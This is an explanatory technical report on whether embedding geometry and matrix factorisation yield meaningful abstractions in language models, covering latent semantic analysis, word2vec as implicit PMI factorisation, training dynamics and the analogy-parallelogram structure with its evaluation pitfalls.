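# Whether embedding geometry and matrix factorisation produce meaningful abstractions in language models

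## Vectors, distances and what would count as an abstraction

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, usually one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It works by arithmetic, so it represents a word, a sentence or another item as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and picture it as a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point, in a space with one dimension for each number. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* (2024) gives 4,096 numbers per word for Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 for OpenAI's GPT-3.

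Researchers once filled in these lists by hand, choosing features such as "furry" or "metallic" and scoring every word on each. Today a training procedure sets the numbers, and a person who inspects the 700th number for *dog* usually can't name a feature it represents. People can, however, interpret the vectors' relative positions. The vector for *dog* is closer to the vector for *cat* than to the vector for *chair*, and similar regularities across tens of thousands of words are why people speak of meaning in these vectors.

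The word "embedding" refers to several different objects. The oldest is a fixed vector for each word, which stays the same wherever the word appears. In an example from Stanford lecture slides, *bank* has the same vector in a sentence about a picnic by the river as in one about withdrawing cash. A model can instead compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so the two uses of *bank* get different vectors. Current language models do both. They are transformers, a type of neural network that starts with a fixed vector for each token and revises it layer by layer, using information from the surrounding tokens. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likens these initial vectors to the older word embeddings and calls them, in effect, the model's lexicon. A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or longer text. The simplest method averages the word vectors, while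 better methods train a model for the purpose. A finding about fixed word vectors may not hold for sentence embeddings or for the vectors in a transformer's middle layers.

### Measuring closeness

Suppose we count how often *cat*, *dog* and *hamster* each occur near *vet* and near *feed* in a small collection of text. For each animal, the two counts form a vector, say (3, 4) for *cat*, (6, 8) for *dog* and (4, 3) for *hamster*.

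The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so cat · dog = 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, found by subtracting one vector from the other, squaring the entries of the result, adding them up and taking the square root. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

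| Pair | Dot product | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| cat, hamster | 24 | 1.41 | 0.96 |

The word nearest to *cat* is *hamster* by Euclidean distance but *dog* by cosine. This is because *dog* appears with the same context words as *cat* in the same proportions, but twice as often. Cosine does not depend on vector length, which in a table of raw counts largely reflects how common a word is. This is one reason cosine is popular.

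The disagreement vanishes once all vectors have length 1. For two such vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖² = u·u + v·v − 2 u·v = 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. Shrinking cat and hamster to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6); their squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and 2 − 2×0.96 is also 0.08. On vectors of length 1, then, the smallest distance and the largest cosine always pick out the same neighbour, and one may speak of "distance" and "similarity" as two readings of one dial.

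### Why neighbours should matter

The distributional hypothesis is that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Counting a word's neighbours is useful for studying meaning only if this is true. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, wrote that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". For example, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in nearly all the same sentences, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share far fewer. The well-known slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from Firth (1957), in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*.

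*What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) shows that Harris and Firth, whom textbooks cite together, differed greatly. Harris wanted to describe language using only the patterns within it. Firth treated the words that habitually occur together as one level of meaning among several, and his account of a text began with the situation, which included who was speaking, what objects were around and what effect the words had. A computer that counts words in a corpus keeps the context of surrounding words but loses most of the situation.

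As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states the distributional hypothesis, similarity of meaning results in similarity of distribution. Anyone who builds vectors from text reasons in the opposite direction, inferring meaning from distribution. This inference can fail because the same environment can fit different meanings. Brunila and LaViolette recount Harris's own observation that "bumped into a pole" could describe either a minor accident or a chance meeting with an East European.

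### Factorising a table

A table of word-pair counts from a real collection of text is enormous and repetitive, because it has one count for each pair of words in the vocabulary. A toy version, again with invented counts, shows how to deal with the repetition.

| | vet | fur | ride | road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| horse | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

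Every row is a weighted sum of two patterns, a vet-and-fur pattern (2, 1, 0, 0) and a ride-and-road pattern (0, 0, 1, 2). Each word can therefore be described by two numbers, its weights on the two patterns: *cat* (2, 0), *dog* (3, 0), *horse* (1, 1) and *bus* (0, 3). A second table gives two numbers for each context word: *vet* (2, 0), *fur* (1, 0), *ride* (0, 1) and *road* (0, 2). The dot product of a word's pair and a context word's pair is the original count. For *horse* and *road*, it is 1×0 + 1×2 = 2.

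Matrix factorisation means writing a large table as the product of two thinner ones in this way. The large table's rank is the smallest number of columns the thin tables need to reproduce it exactly, which is 2 here. Each word's pair of numbers is already a small embedding. Factorising a table this small saves no space, but a table of 50,000 words by 50,000 contexts holds 2.5 billion counts, while two thin tables with 300 columns each hold 30 million numbers.

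A real table is too irregular for a small exact factorisation, so the factorisation has to be approximate. Many choices of columns also give the same products, because we can mix the columns in the word table and undo the mixing in the context table. Singular value decomposition selects one choice by finding directions at right angles to each other and ranking them by how much of the table each accounts for. Keeping the top few gives the closest approximation possible with that many columns, as measured by squared error. Brunila and LaViolette note that in the 1990s this method produced some of the first compact word vectors.

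The directions need not match a reader's categories. In the toy table, the leading direction gives *vet* and *fur* large weights, but it also gives *ride* and *road* small ones, because *horse* occurs with words from both pairs. The table has no label for "animal" or "vehicle", and the factorisation does not guarantee a direction for either.

Principal components come from the same computation, done after subtracting each column's average from its entries. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. In the toy table, the first component carries about 96 percent of the variation, and the words fall along it in the order dog, cat, horse, bus. One might label this axis, computed from sixteen counts, "animal to vehicle". Whether it counts as an abstraction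 depends on what one requires of an abstraction.

### Three tests of abstraction

In this report, an abstraction is a representation of what different items share. We can test a model's vectors for abstractions in three ways, each stricter than the last.

The *grouping* test checks whether items that share a property lie close together despite differences on the surface. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science plots 569 nouns, reduced from 300 dimensions to their first two principal components. People, animals and foods occupy different regions, and *mayonnaise*, *ketchup* and *mustard* are closer to each other than to *jam* or *syrup*. The names of the three condiments are not spelled alike, so spelling cannot explain the cluster. But the test is weak, because with enough words and properties, an observer who names the clusters after seeing the plot will nearly always find some that fit.

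*Generalisation* is the test of whether a direction or region found with some items also works for items that weren't used to find it. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give an exact measure of this. Suppose a network is shown pictures of red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting its average vector for the red circles from its average vector for the red squares gives a "shape" direction for red items. The same calculation on the blue items gives a second shape direction. Yang and colleagues define "abstraction" as the cosine between the two directions, α. When α = 1, the network encodes shape in the same way for both colours.

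The score matters because it governs how well a linear probe carries over. A linear probe is a simple linear predictor that researchers train to read a property off a model's vectors. If one builds a shape probe from red items only and tries it on blue ones, its error rate, under mild assumptions, is approximately

Φ(−α · ‖u_blue‖ / 2σ_blue),

where ‖u_blue‖ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ_blue is the scatter of the blue items along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the distance is four times the scatter. With α = 1 the probe errs on about 2 percent of blue items, with α = 0.5 on about 16 percent, and with α = 0 it does no better than a coin.

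Four points can pass grouping but fail generalisation. Suppose the red square is at (0, 2), the blue square at (1, 2), the red circle at (0, 0) and the blue circle at (3, 2). The squares are each other's nearest neighbours despite their different colours. But the shape direction for red items is vertical, and the blue square and blue circle are at the same height, so the rule learned from the red items cannot distinguish the blue ones.

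Trained networks tend to fall between the extremes, and the degree of generalisation varies within a network. Yang and colleagues tracked an image network during training and saw α rise, fall and then level off well below 1. In the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3, they found that α is lower after a layer's nonlinear step (the operation that does more than add and scale values) than just before it.

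A probe trained on every condition can succeed without showing that the encoding generalises. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had Llama and Qwen models play a guessing game with nonsense words such as *baf* and *teq*. A hidden rule determined whether the right answer to each word was "left" or "right", and from time to time the rule flipped without notice, reversing every answer. A player who infers the flip from one mistake can correct its answers to the other words before seeing them again. Zeng and Wang sorted the models' internal vectors into eight conditions. Eight points can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and in a space of thousands of dimensions a probe can usually find a flat boundary for every split, including the meaningless ones. So they also trained probes on some conditions and tested them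 on others. On this test, the models encoded the hidden rule more consistently in the sessions where they inferred the flip.

*Use* means that the model's output depends on the structure. A property can generalise perfectly without affecting the output. Imagine a network whose internal vectors have three entries, with shape stored in the third in the same way for every colour, and whose output is the sum of the other two. A probe will read shape without error, but overwriting the third entry would never change the output. Much research on the insides of language models risks mistaking a readable variable for a causal one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a growing body of work, on topics including arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall, that assumes a model's causal variables can be read out linearly.

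Zeng and Wang have some evidence that models use the consistent geometry. When they added a training term that pushed the higher layers towards it, the share of sessions with successful inference rose 2.7-fold. But further training changes many weights at once, so the better geometry may have accompanied the improvement without causing it. Researchers can test this more directly with a causal intervention, in which they change an internal vector, leave the weights alone, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

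### The argument from distance to understanding

Three claims about embeddings each need their own evidence: that distances between vectors follow meaning, that the model has formed abstractions, and that it understands. People who are impressed by embeddings often infer the second from the first and the third from the second.

The claim that distances follow meaning is a claim about correlation, which can be tested against human judgements and behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that word vectors match many human judgements (*cord* is like *string* and unlike *smile*) and also how quickly people recognise *doctor* just after *hospital*. Such results show at most that the vectors group related words together.

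Harris saw the difficulty with the step to abstraction seventy years ago, though he had human speakers in mind. He held that distributional structure exists in a language as much as any scientific structure exists in the data it describes. Whether it also exists in the speakers was a separate question of fact, which required outside evidence such as association tests or the new words that people coin. The same distinction applies to models. A factorised table of counts shows that the structure is in the text, but tests of generalisation and use on a particular model are needed to show that the model has a general form of that structure and computes with it.

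Understanding raises a different problem, that of grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about. Quanta Magazine compares embeddings to a map whose coordinates refer only to one another and to no territory, so the map lacks grounding. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the problem as unresolved even for models that take in images as well as text. A model might pass all three tests on the word *cat* and still have no connection to any cat. How much that would count against the model depends on which of several senses of "understanding" is meant.

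## How factorising word counts produces word vectors

### Latent semantic analysis

The first major claim that factorising a table of word counts yields something like word meaning came from psychology. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, began by asking how a typical American seventh-grader learns 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly from reading, when the paragraphs she reads in a day should teach her fewer than three. They proposed that each paragraph also improves her grasp of words that aren't in it, because what she learns about some words constrains what others can mean.

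To see how far this could go, they used latent semantic analysis, a method from document search. They took the opening text of 30,473 articles in an encyclopedia for young students (4.6 million words) and counted how often each of 60,768 words occurred in each article. A word's context was a whole passage of about 150 words, without regard to word order. They replaced each count n with ln(1 + n), so that a word's tenth occurrence in a passage adds less than its second, and divided the result by the word's entropy, which is high for words spread evenly over many articles, such as *the*. Singular value decomposition reduced each word's row from 30,473 numbers to about 300.

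The test was 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Each question gives a word and four alternatives, and the method's answer was the alternative whose vector had the largest cosine with the question word's vector. It scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4 percent. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6.

The score depended heavily on the number of dimensions. After a correction for guessing, it was 52.5 percent with about 300 dimensions, 13 percent with two or three, and 16 percent with the full rows and no factorisation. The full rows do badly because two words that never share an article have a cosine of exactly 0, and synonyms often appear in different articles, since a writer who has used *overweight* has little need of *corpulent*. Factorisation can give such words similar vectors based on the other words each occurs with.

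This test checks groupings against an answer key that examiners wrote in advance, so the result can't be explained by people naming clusters after seeing them. With only 80 questions, however, the margin of error on 64 percent is about 10 points either way. Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005) addressed this weakness in *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy* by generating a similar test with thousands of questions. Landauer and Dumais also reported their most successful runs, which slightly overstates the method's accuracy. Neither the small sample nor the choice of runs could account for a rise from 16 percent to over 50 percent.

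They offered two interpretations of the result. The cautious one is that a good part of the knowledge needed for a vocabulary test can be inferred from patterns of usage alone. The bolder one is that people acquire knowledge in general by an equivalent process. The synonym scores support the cautious interpretation, but a matching score is weak evidence for the bolder one, because two very different processes can get the same number of questions right.

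### What word2vec optimises

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec in 2013. It goes through a text and adjusts word vectors a little at a time, using a training method called skip-gram with negative sampling. It never builds a table of word counts, so it looks nothing like matrix factorisation.

The method gives each word two vectors, one for its role as the central word and one for its role as a neighbour, or context word. At each step it takes a real pair from the text, say *cat* with *vet* two words away, and makes k fake pairs by matching *cat* with k context words drawn at random. The vectors then have to tell the real pair from the fakes. The model's estimate of the probability that a pair is real is

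σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where x is the dot product of the central word's vector and the context word's vector. Training raises x for real pairs and lowers it for fakes.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which values of x this procedure aims for. Let n(w,c) be the number of times word w occurs with context c, n(w) and n(c) the number of pairs that contain each, and N the number of pairs in the whole text. Each of the n(w) real pairs with w brings k fakes, and a fraction n(c)/N of these fakes will happen to use c. Over the whole text, then, the part of the objective that concerns this one pair is

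ℓ(x) = n(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · n(w) · n(c)/N · log σ(−x).

The first term rewards a high x for the real occurrences and the second rewards a low x for the fakes. To find the best compromise, set the derivative to zero:

n(w,c) · σ(−x) − k · n(w) · n(c)/N · σ(x) = 0.

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this rearranges to

eˣ = [n(w,c) · N] / [n(w) · n(c)] · 1/k,

and taking logarithms gives

x = log{[n(w,c) · N] / [n(w) · n(c)]} − log k.

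The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how much more often they co-occur than they would by chance. Linguists had used it as a measure of association since about 1990. The best dot product for each pair under the word2vec objective is PMI − log k, even though no measure of association appears in that objective.

Suppose a text yields 10,000 pairs, of which 100 have *cat* as the central word and 50 have *vet* as the context. If words were paired at random, *cat* and *vet* would occur together 100 × 50/10,000 = 0.5 times on average. If they occur together 5 times, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is ln 10 = 2.30. With k = 5, training produces on average 2.5 fake *cat*–*vet* pairs against the 5 real ones, so the best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is 5/7.5, or two thirds. The dot product that gives this estimate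 is 2.30 − ln 5 = 0.69.

Training to the optimum would therefore factorise the table of PMI − log k into two thin tables, one holding the central words' vectors and the other the context vectors. The table being factorised depends on the training procedure. By default, word2vec draws the fakes from a flatter distribution than the words' real frequencies, and this distribution then replaces the context frequency in the PMI. Noise-contrastive estimation, a related training method, factorises a table of log conditional probabilities instead.

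The derivation treats x for each pair as a number that training can set freely. In fact the dot products depend on each other, because changing the vector for *cat* changes its product with every context. Matching the PMI table exactly takes as many dimensions as the table's rank. Levy and Goldberg didn't meet this condition, with vectors of at most 1,000 entries for a vocabulary of 189,533 words, and in practice nobody else does either. Most pairs of words also never occur together, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, which no finite vectors can produce.

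With too few dimensions, some dot products can't equal their target values, and the objective determines which pairs have the larger errors. Both terms of ℓ(x) are proportional to counts, so if one pair has a hundred times as many real and fake occurrences as another, the same error in x changes ℓ(x) by a hundred times as much. Training therefore amounts to a weighted factorisation that fits frequent pairs closely and allows larger errors on rare ones.

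### Factorising the table directly

If word2vec indirectly factorises a table, one could build the table and factorise it directly. Levy and Goldberg tried this on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, counting the two words on either side of each word as its context. They subtracted log k from each PMI and, to remove the infinities, replaced every negative result with zero. They defended discarding the negative values by noting that people easily think of words that go together, such as *Canada* and *snow*, but find it much harder to think of words that don't. They then used the table's rows as word vectors, both whole and reduced to 1,000 dimensions by singular value decomposition.

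They compared these vectors with word2vec's on two kinds of task. The similarity tasks (WordSim353 and MEN) use pairs of words that people have rated for similarity. The score is the correlation between the human ranking of the pairs and the ranking by cosine similarity. The analogy tasks consist of questions such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?", and the score is the percentage of correct answers. One analogy set has a mix of question types, and the other tests only grammatical forms (*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to *smartest*). The table gives each method's best result over three values of k.

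| Method | WordSim353 | MEN | Mixed analogies | Grammatical analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rows | 0.687 | 0.721 | 65.5% | 46.6% |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.691 | 0.735 | 56.7% | 44.8% |
| word2vec | 0.666 | 0.716 | 61.9% | 62.7% |

The three methods perform about equally on similarity, with direct factorisation slightly ahead. Direct factorisation does worse on analogies, scoring 18 points lower on the grammatical ones.

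Levy and Goldberg also measured how close each method came to the best possible value of word2vec's objective. Whole rows of the PMI table came within a ten-thousandth of a percent. With 1,000 dimensions, word2vec missed by 6 to 7 percent but did far better on the grammatical analogies. Its success at analogies evidently depends on which approximation of the PMI table it learns, not on how accurate that approximation is. The 2014 derivation does not determine which approximation it learns.

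They guessed that the weighting explains the difference. Grammatical analogies depend on very common context words such as *the*, *many* and *will*. Word2vec training gives pairs with such words a lot of weight, while singular value decomposition weights every cell of the table equally.

### Which approximation training finds

An exact answer came eleven years later, for a close relative of word2vec. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified the objective before solving it. They replaced the logarithms with the first few terms of their Taylor series around x = 0, which makes the objective for each pair a parabola. They also used a single vector per word. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j co-occur, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the quantity to minimise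 for one pair is, with equal weight on real and fake pairs,

P_ij · (x²/4 − x) + P_i P_j · (x²/4 + x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the new target for the dot product:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)].

This is the observed rate of co-occurrence minus the chance rate, divided by the average of the two. It equals 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the ratio of the observed rate to the chance rate, so like PMI it depends only on r.

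| Observed rate ÷ chance rate | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.96 |

PMI and M* are almost the same for word pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, but they differ at the extremes. PMI has no upper or lower limit, while M* stays between −2 and 2. A method that minimises squared error on a PMI table uses most of its few dimensions to fit pairs that hardly ever co-occur, because those pairs produce the largest errors. The limits on M* cap how much such pairs can contribute to the error.

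The solution requires one more idea. An eigenvector of a table like M* is a list with one number per word, such that multiplying the table by the list returns the same list multiplied by a constant. The constant is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the vocabulary, and a large eigenvalue means that the pattern accounts for a lot of the table. Karkada and colleagues proved that if every pair carries the same total weight, the best vectors with d dimensions come from the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The kth number in the vector for word i is

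W_ik = √λ_k · v_ik,

where λ_k is the kth largest eigenvalue and v_ik is word i's entry in the matching eigenvector. Any rotation of all the vectors together does equally well, because rotation leaves dot products unchanged.

To check the approximation, they trained word2vec on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200 dimensions, and compared it with direct factorisations of the same size. On a standard set of analogies, word2vec scored 68.0 percent and the factorisation of M* scored 66.3 percent. Factorising positive PMI, the table with negative values set to zero, scored 50.6 percent, and factorising plain PMI scored only 8.4 percent. On WordSim353, M* and positive PMI scored almost the same, at 0.683 and 0.690.

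The factorisation of M* gives every cell equal weight and still nearly matches word2vec, which is evidence against the guess that weighting explains word2vec's advantage. Most of the advantage seems to come from how the table treats pairs that rarely co-occur. These results don't settle the question, because Levy and Goldberg found their largest gap on purely grammatical analogies, and the standard set includes many other kinds.

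### The order of learning

The same mathematics predicts what happens during training. Suppose the vectors start out tiny, with variance s² along each direction. The variance along the kth eigenvector then follows an S-shaped curve up to its final value λ_k, and it gets about halfway at time

τ_k = (1/λ_k) · ln(λ_k / s²).

During training, word vectors acquire patterns in order of eigenvalue, largest first. A broad pattern that affects many words appears early and quickly, while a fainter one appears later. Each new pattern adds one to the effective rank of the vectors, until there are as many patterns as dimensions. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

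Karkada and colleagues examined the words closest to each direction. In both word2vec and their simplified model, the first direction is closest to personal names (*jones*, *scott*, *david*), the second to words about government and the third to words about geography. These are common subjects of Wikipedia articles, so the leading directions correspond to topics in the corpus. A later direction, close to *combat*, *enemy* and *artillery*, is still easy to label, but the words nearest the hundredth direction in the simplified model include *doctor*, *bar*, *disc* and *oregon*, which have no obvious label. People choose the labels after seeing the words, as with any cluster, but the directions can be calculated in advance from the word counts using the theory.

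The result rests on four assumptions. The two technical ones are that the vectors start very small and that training moves in infinitely small steps over the whole corpus. Experiments with ordinary starting values and step sizes still agreed well with the predictions. The other two assumptions change the algorithm. One replaces the logarithms with a parabola, which hardly altered the course of learning when the researchers tested it alone. The other gives every pair equal weight, which makes the patterns appear cleanly one after another. In real word2vec, the patterns mix somewhat. For vectors that start out random, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation that they expect can be made rigorous, but they have not yet done so. They did not test other embedding methods, such as GloVe, or the largest models.

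### Four words in two dimensions

A table small enough to solve by hand shows what keeping only the top eigenvectors does to similarity. Take four words and suppose M* has these values:

| | cat | dog | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| bus | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.8, because every row adds up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8. The eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from vehicles, has eigenvalue 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4. The remaining two eigenvectors are (1, −1, 0, 0), the difference between *cat* and *dog*, and (0, 0, 1, −1), the difference between *car* and *bus*. Each has eigenvalue 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

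Scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. In the first pattern each word then gets √1.8 × 0.5 = 0.671, and in the second it gets plus or minus √1.4 × 0.5 = 0.592. With two dimensions the vectors are

cat = dog = (0.671, 0.592) and car = bus = (0.671, −0.592).

The cosine between *cat* and *dog* has risen from 0.6 to 1, and the cosine between *cat* and *car* from 0.1 to 0.125. If we kept four dimensions, *cat* and *dog* would differ only in their third entry, which would be 0.447 for *cat* and −0.447 for *dog*. Dropping that entry lowers the dot product of *cat* with itself from 1 to 0.8 and raises its dot product with *dog* from 0.6 to 0.8, so both dot products now equal their former average. The dot product of *cat* and *car* is still exactly 0.1, and their cosine rises only because the vectors are shorter.

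So the computation forms the group "animals" only by removing what distinguishes the two words, without using a concept of an animal. If this is abstraction, it is so in the old sense of leaving out details.

Training passes through the same state, because the model learns the broad category before the distinction within it. With a starting variance of 0.001, the formula for τ gives 4.2 for the pattern common to all four words, 5.2 for the pattern separating animals from vehicles, and 15 for each difference within a pair. At time 10 the first two patterns are complete, but the difference between *cat* and *dog* has reached only about an eighth of its final variance, and the cosine between their vectors is 0.94. With four dimensions and enough time, the cosine will fall to 0.6.

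### Noise or meaning

Whether the deletion is a gain depends on where the 0.4 came from, although the arithmetic is the same in either case. If *cat* and *dog* really appear in the same contexts, and their rows differ only by chance because the text was short, merging them corrects an error. But if the rows differ because cats purr and dogs bark, merging them destroys that information, and nothing that works only from the two-dimensional vectors can recover it.

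Landauer and Dumais illustrate the point with three houses. Jack estimates by eye that house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 apart. He tells Jill, who plots the houses as a triangle. Jack then adds that all three stand on one straight, flat road. Jill now knows that the two short distances must add up to the long one, so she improves all three estimates by changing them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. If the road actually bends, the same correction makes good estimates worse. Their method made both kinds of error on a synonym test, scoring badly with no dimension reduction and just as badly when reduced to two or three dimensions.

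Truncation keeps the patterns with large eigenvalues, and a pattern's eigenvalue grows with the number of words that take part in it. Suppose each of the four words above stands for 100 words that behave exactly like it. The eigenvalues become 180, 140, 40 and 40. If every cell also contains a random error of typical size 0.3, a standard result on random tables puts the largest eigenvalue that such errors produce at about 2 × 0.3 × √400 = 12. The difference between cat-like and dog-like words has an eigenvalue of 40, well above that. Keeping four dimensions therefore preserves all the structure and discards almost nothing but noise. In the original table of four words, the same random errors would produce eigenvalues of around 1, enough to obscure the difference between cat and dog, which has an eigenvalue of only 0.4.

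In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) deleted every co-occurrence of one month's name with another's from their Wikipedia table, 144 cells in all. The vectors they computed from the remaining counts still put the months in calendar order. Time of year is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects which words appear. It affects thousands of rows in the table (*ski* goes with *December*, *beach* with *August*), and together these rows carry the information that the deleted cells had contained.

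Distinctions that few words share do not get this protection. If only two of the 400 words in the enlarged example differ from each other, by as much as *cat* and *dog* did at first, that difference still has an eigenvalue of about 0.4, far below the noise. Truncation will remove it even if it is real, because an eigenvalue's size depends on how widespread and strong a pattern is, not on whether the pattern is true or useful.

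No clear cutoff separates the directions that carry meaning from those that carry noise. Karkada, Simon and colleagues subtracted the vectors of related verb forms, such as *going* from *went*, and measured how much the differences had in common across verbs. Most of the common part came from a few leading directions. As they kept more directions, the common part first grew relative to the scatter between verbs and then shrank. Accuracy on analogies often stayed high even then, because extra dimensions also move the wrong answers further away. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes analogy structure as present in the top eigenvectors, growing stronger as more are added, and then levelling off.

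The best number of dimensions therefore depends on the task. A method does better on a synonym test if it treats *overweight* and *corpulent* as one word, but doing the same to *cat* and *dog* makes it worse at answering which animal barks.

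## Why the vectors form parallelograms, circles and trees

Factorisation builds word vectors from the leading eigenvectors of a table of word statistics, so a regular shape among the vectors must come from a regularity in the table. Researchers have traced three shapes to the table: the parallelograms behind verbal analogies, the circle formed by the months, and the nested splits of a taxonomy.

### Parallelograms

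The best-known shape comes from an equation between word vectors, king − man + woman ≈ queen. Rearranged, it becomes king − man ≈ queen − woman, which makes the four words the corners of a parallelogram.

Korchinski and colleagues derive the parallelogram from a simple model of text. Each word has d attributes, such as royal or not royal and male or female, each with the value +1 or −1. The rate at which two words occur together, divided by the rate expected by chance, is a product with one factor for each attribute. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s if the words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s measures how strongly the attribute affects which words appear together.

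The logarithm turns this product into a sum. If the two words have the values a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, then

PMI = constant + β₁a₁b₁ + β₂a₂b₂ + …, with β = ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)].

Changing a word's first attribute from −1 to +1 therefore adds 2β₁b₁ to its PMI with each other word, whatever its remaining attributes are. Suppose s is 0.8 for royalty and 0.5 for gender. The PMI table is then

| | king | queen | man | woman |
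|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.99 | −0.11 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| queen | −0.11 | 0.99 | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| man | −1.20 | −2.30 | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| woman | −2.30 | −1.20 | −0.11 | 0.99 |

Subtracting the row for *man* from the row for *king* gives (2.20, 2.20, −2.20, −2.20), up to rounding, and subtracting *woman* from *queen* gives the same result, so the four rows form an exact parallelogram. Without the logarithm they do not, because the same subtractions on the raw ratios give different results, (2.4, 0.8, −2.4, −0.8) and (0.8, 2.4, −0.8, −2.4).

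The PMI table consists of a constant and one pattern for each of the d attributes, so its rank is at most d + 1, regardless of how many words it covers. The table of raw ratios also has a pattern for every combination of attributes, with an eigenvalue proportional to the product of their strengths. Here the combination of royalty and gender has strength 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is less than either alone. Keeping only the three leading patterns therefore still gives an exact parallelogram, but adding the fourth distorts it. A third attribute of strength 0.3 would rank below this combination, so keeping enough dimensions to include the attribute would also include the combination.

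Wikipedia behaves as this predicts. Korchinski and colleagues used a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the standard set of 19,544 analogies. Vectors made from the logarithm were more accurate than vectors made from raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added. (They added 0.01 to each ratio first, which avoids the infinities that spoil a plain PMI table.)

The model assumes a word for every combination of attributes, which no language has. In a simulation with 12 attributes, and so 4,096 possible words, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15 percent of the words and added noise. The analogies still worked well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

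Earlier explanations started from the idea that, for any context word, the ratio of its frequency near *king* to its frequency near *queen* is about the same as the ratio for *man* and *woman*. The attribute model explains this, since both pairs differ in the same single attribute, which contributes the same factor to each ratio. *Analogies Explained* (2019) instead uses paraphrase. It proves that where vectors factorise PMI, a combination of word vectors equals another word's vector to the extent that the word paraphrases the combination, and it gives explicit terms for the error. The size of that error in real vectors has to be measured, and the usual analogy test measures it poorly.

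### What the analogy test measures

The analogy test starts with three words, such as *debug*, *debugging* and *scream*, and the answer is the word whose vector has the largest cosine with debugging − debug + scream. Most studies exclude the three given words as answers. When Linzen (2016) allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the third given word (here *scream*) in 93 percent of cases and the second (*debugging*) in another 5 percent.

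A pair's offset is the difference between its two word vectors. If all word vectors have length 1 and the two offsets are equally long, the landing point is closer to *screaming* than to *scream* only when the angle between the offsets is less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). Under these assumptions, the offsets were more than 60 degrees apart in at least 93 percent of the questions, far from the 0 degrees (a cosine of 1) of an exact parallelogram.

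Excluding the given words from the possible answers hides this and lets the method succeed for the wrong reason, because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is often its plural. Linzen found that answering with the third word's nearest neighbour, and ignoring the other two words, got 70 percent of the plural questions right. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45 percent right.

He also reversed the questions. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For American cities and their states, it fell from 69 to 17 percent, which could be because many cities share a state, so their offsets can't all be equal. But countries don't share capitals, and accuracy on the common ones still fell from 90 to 53 percent.

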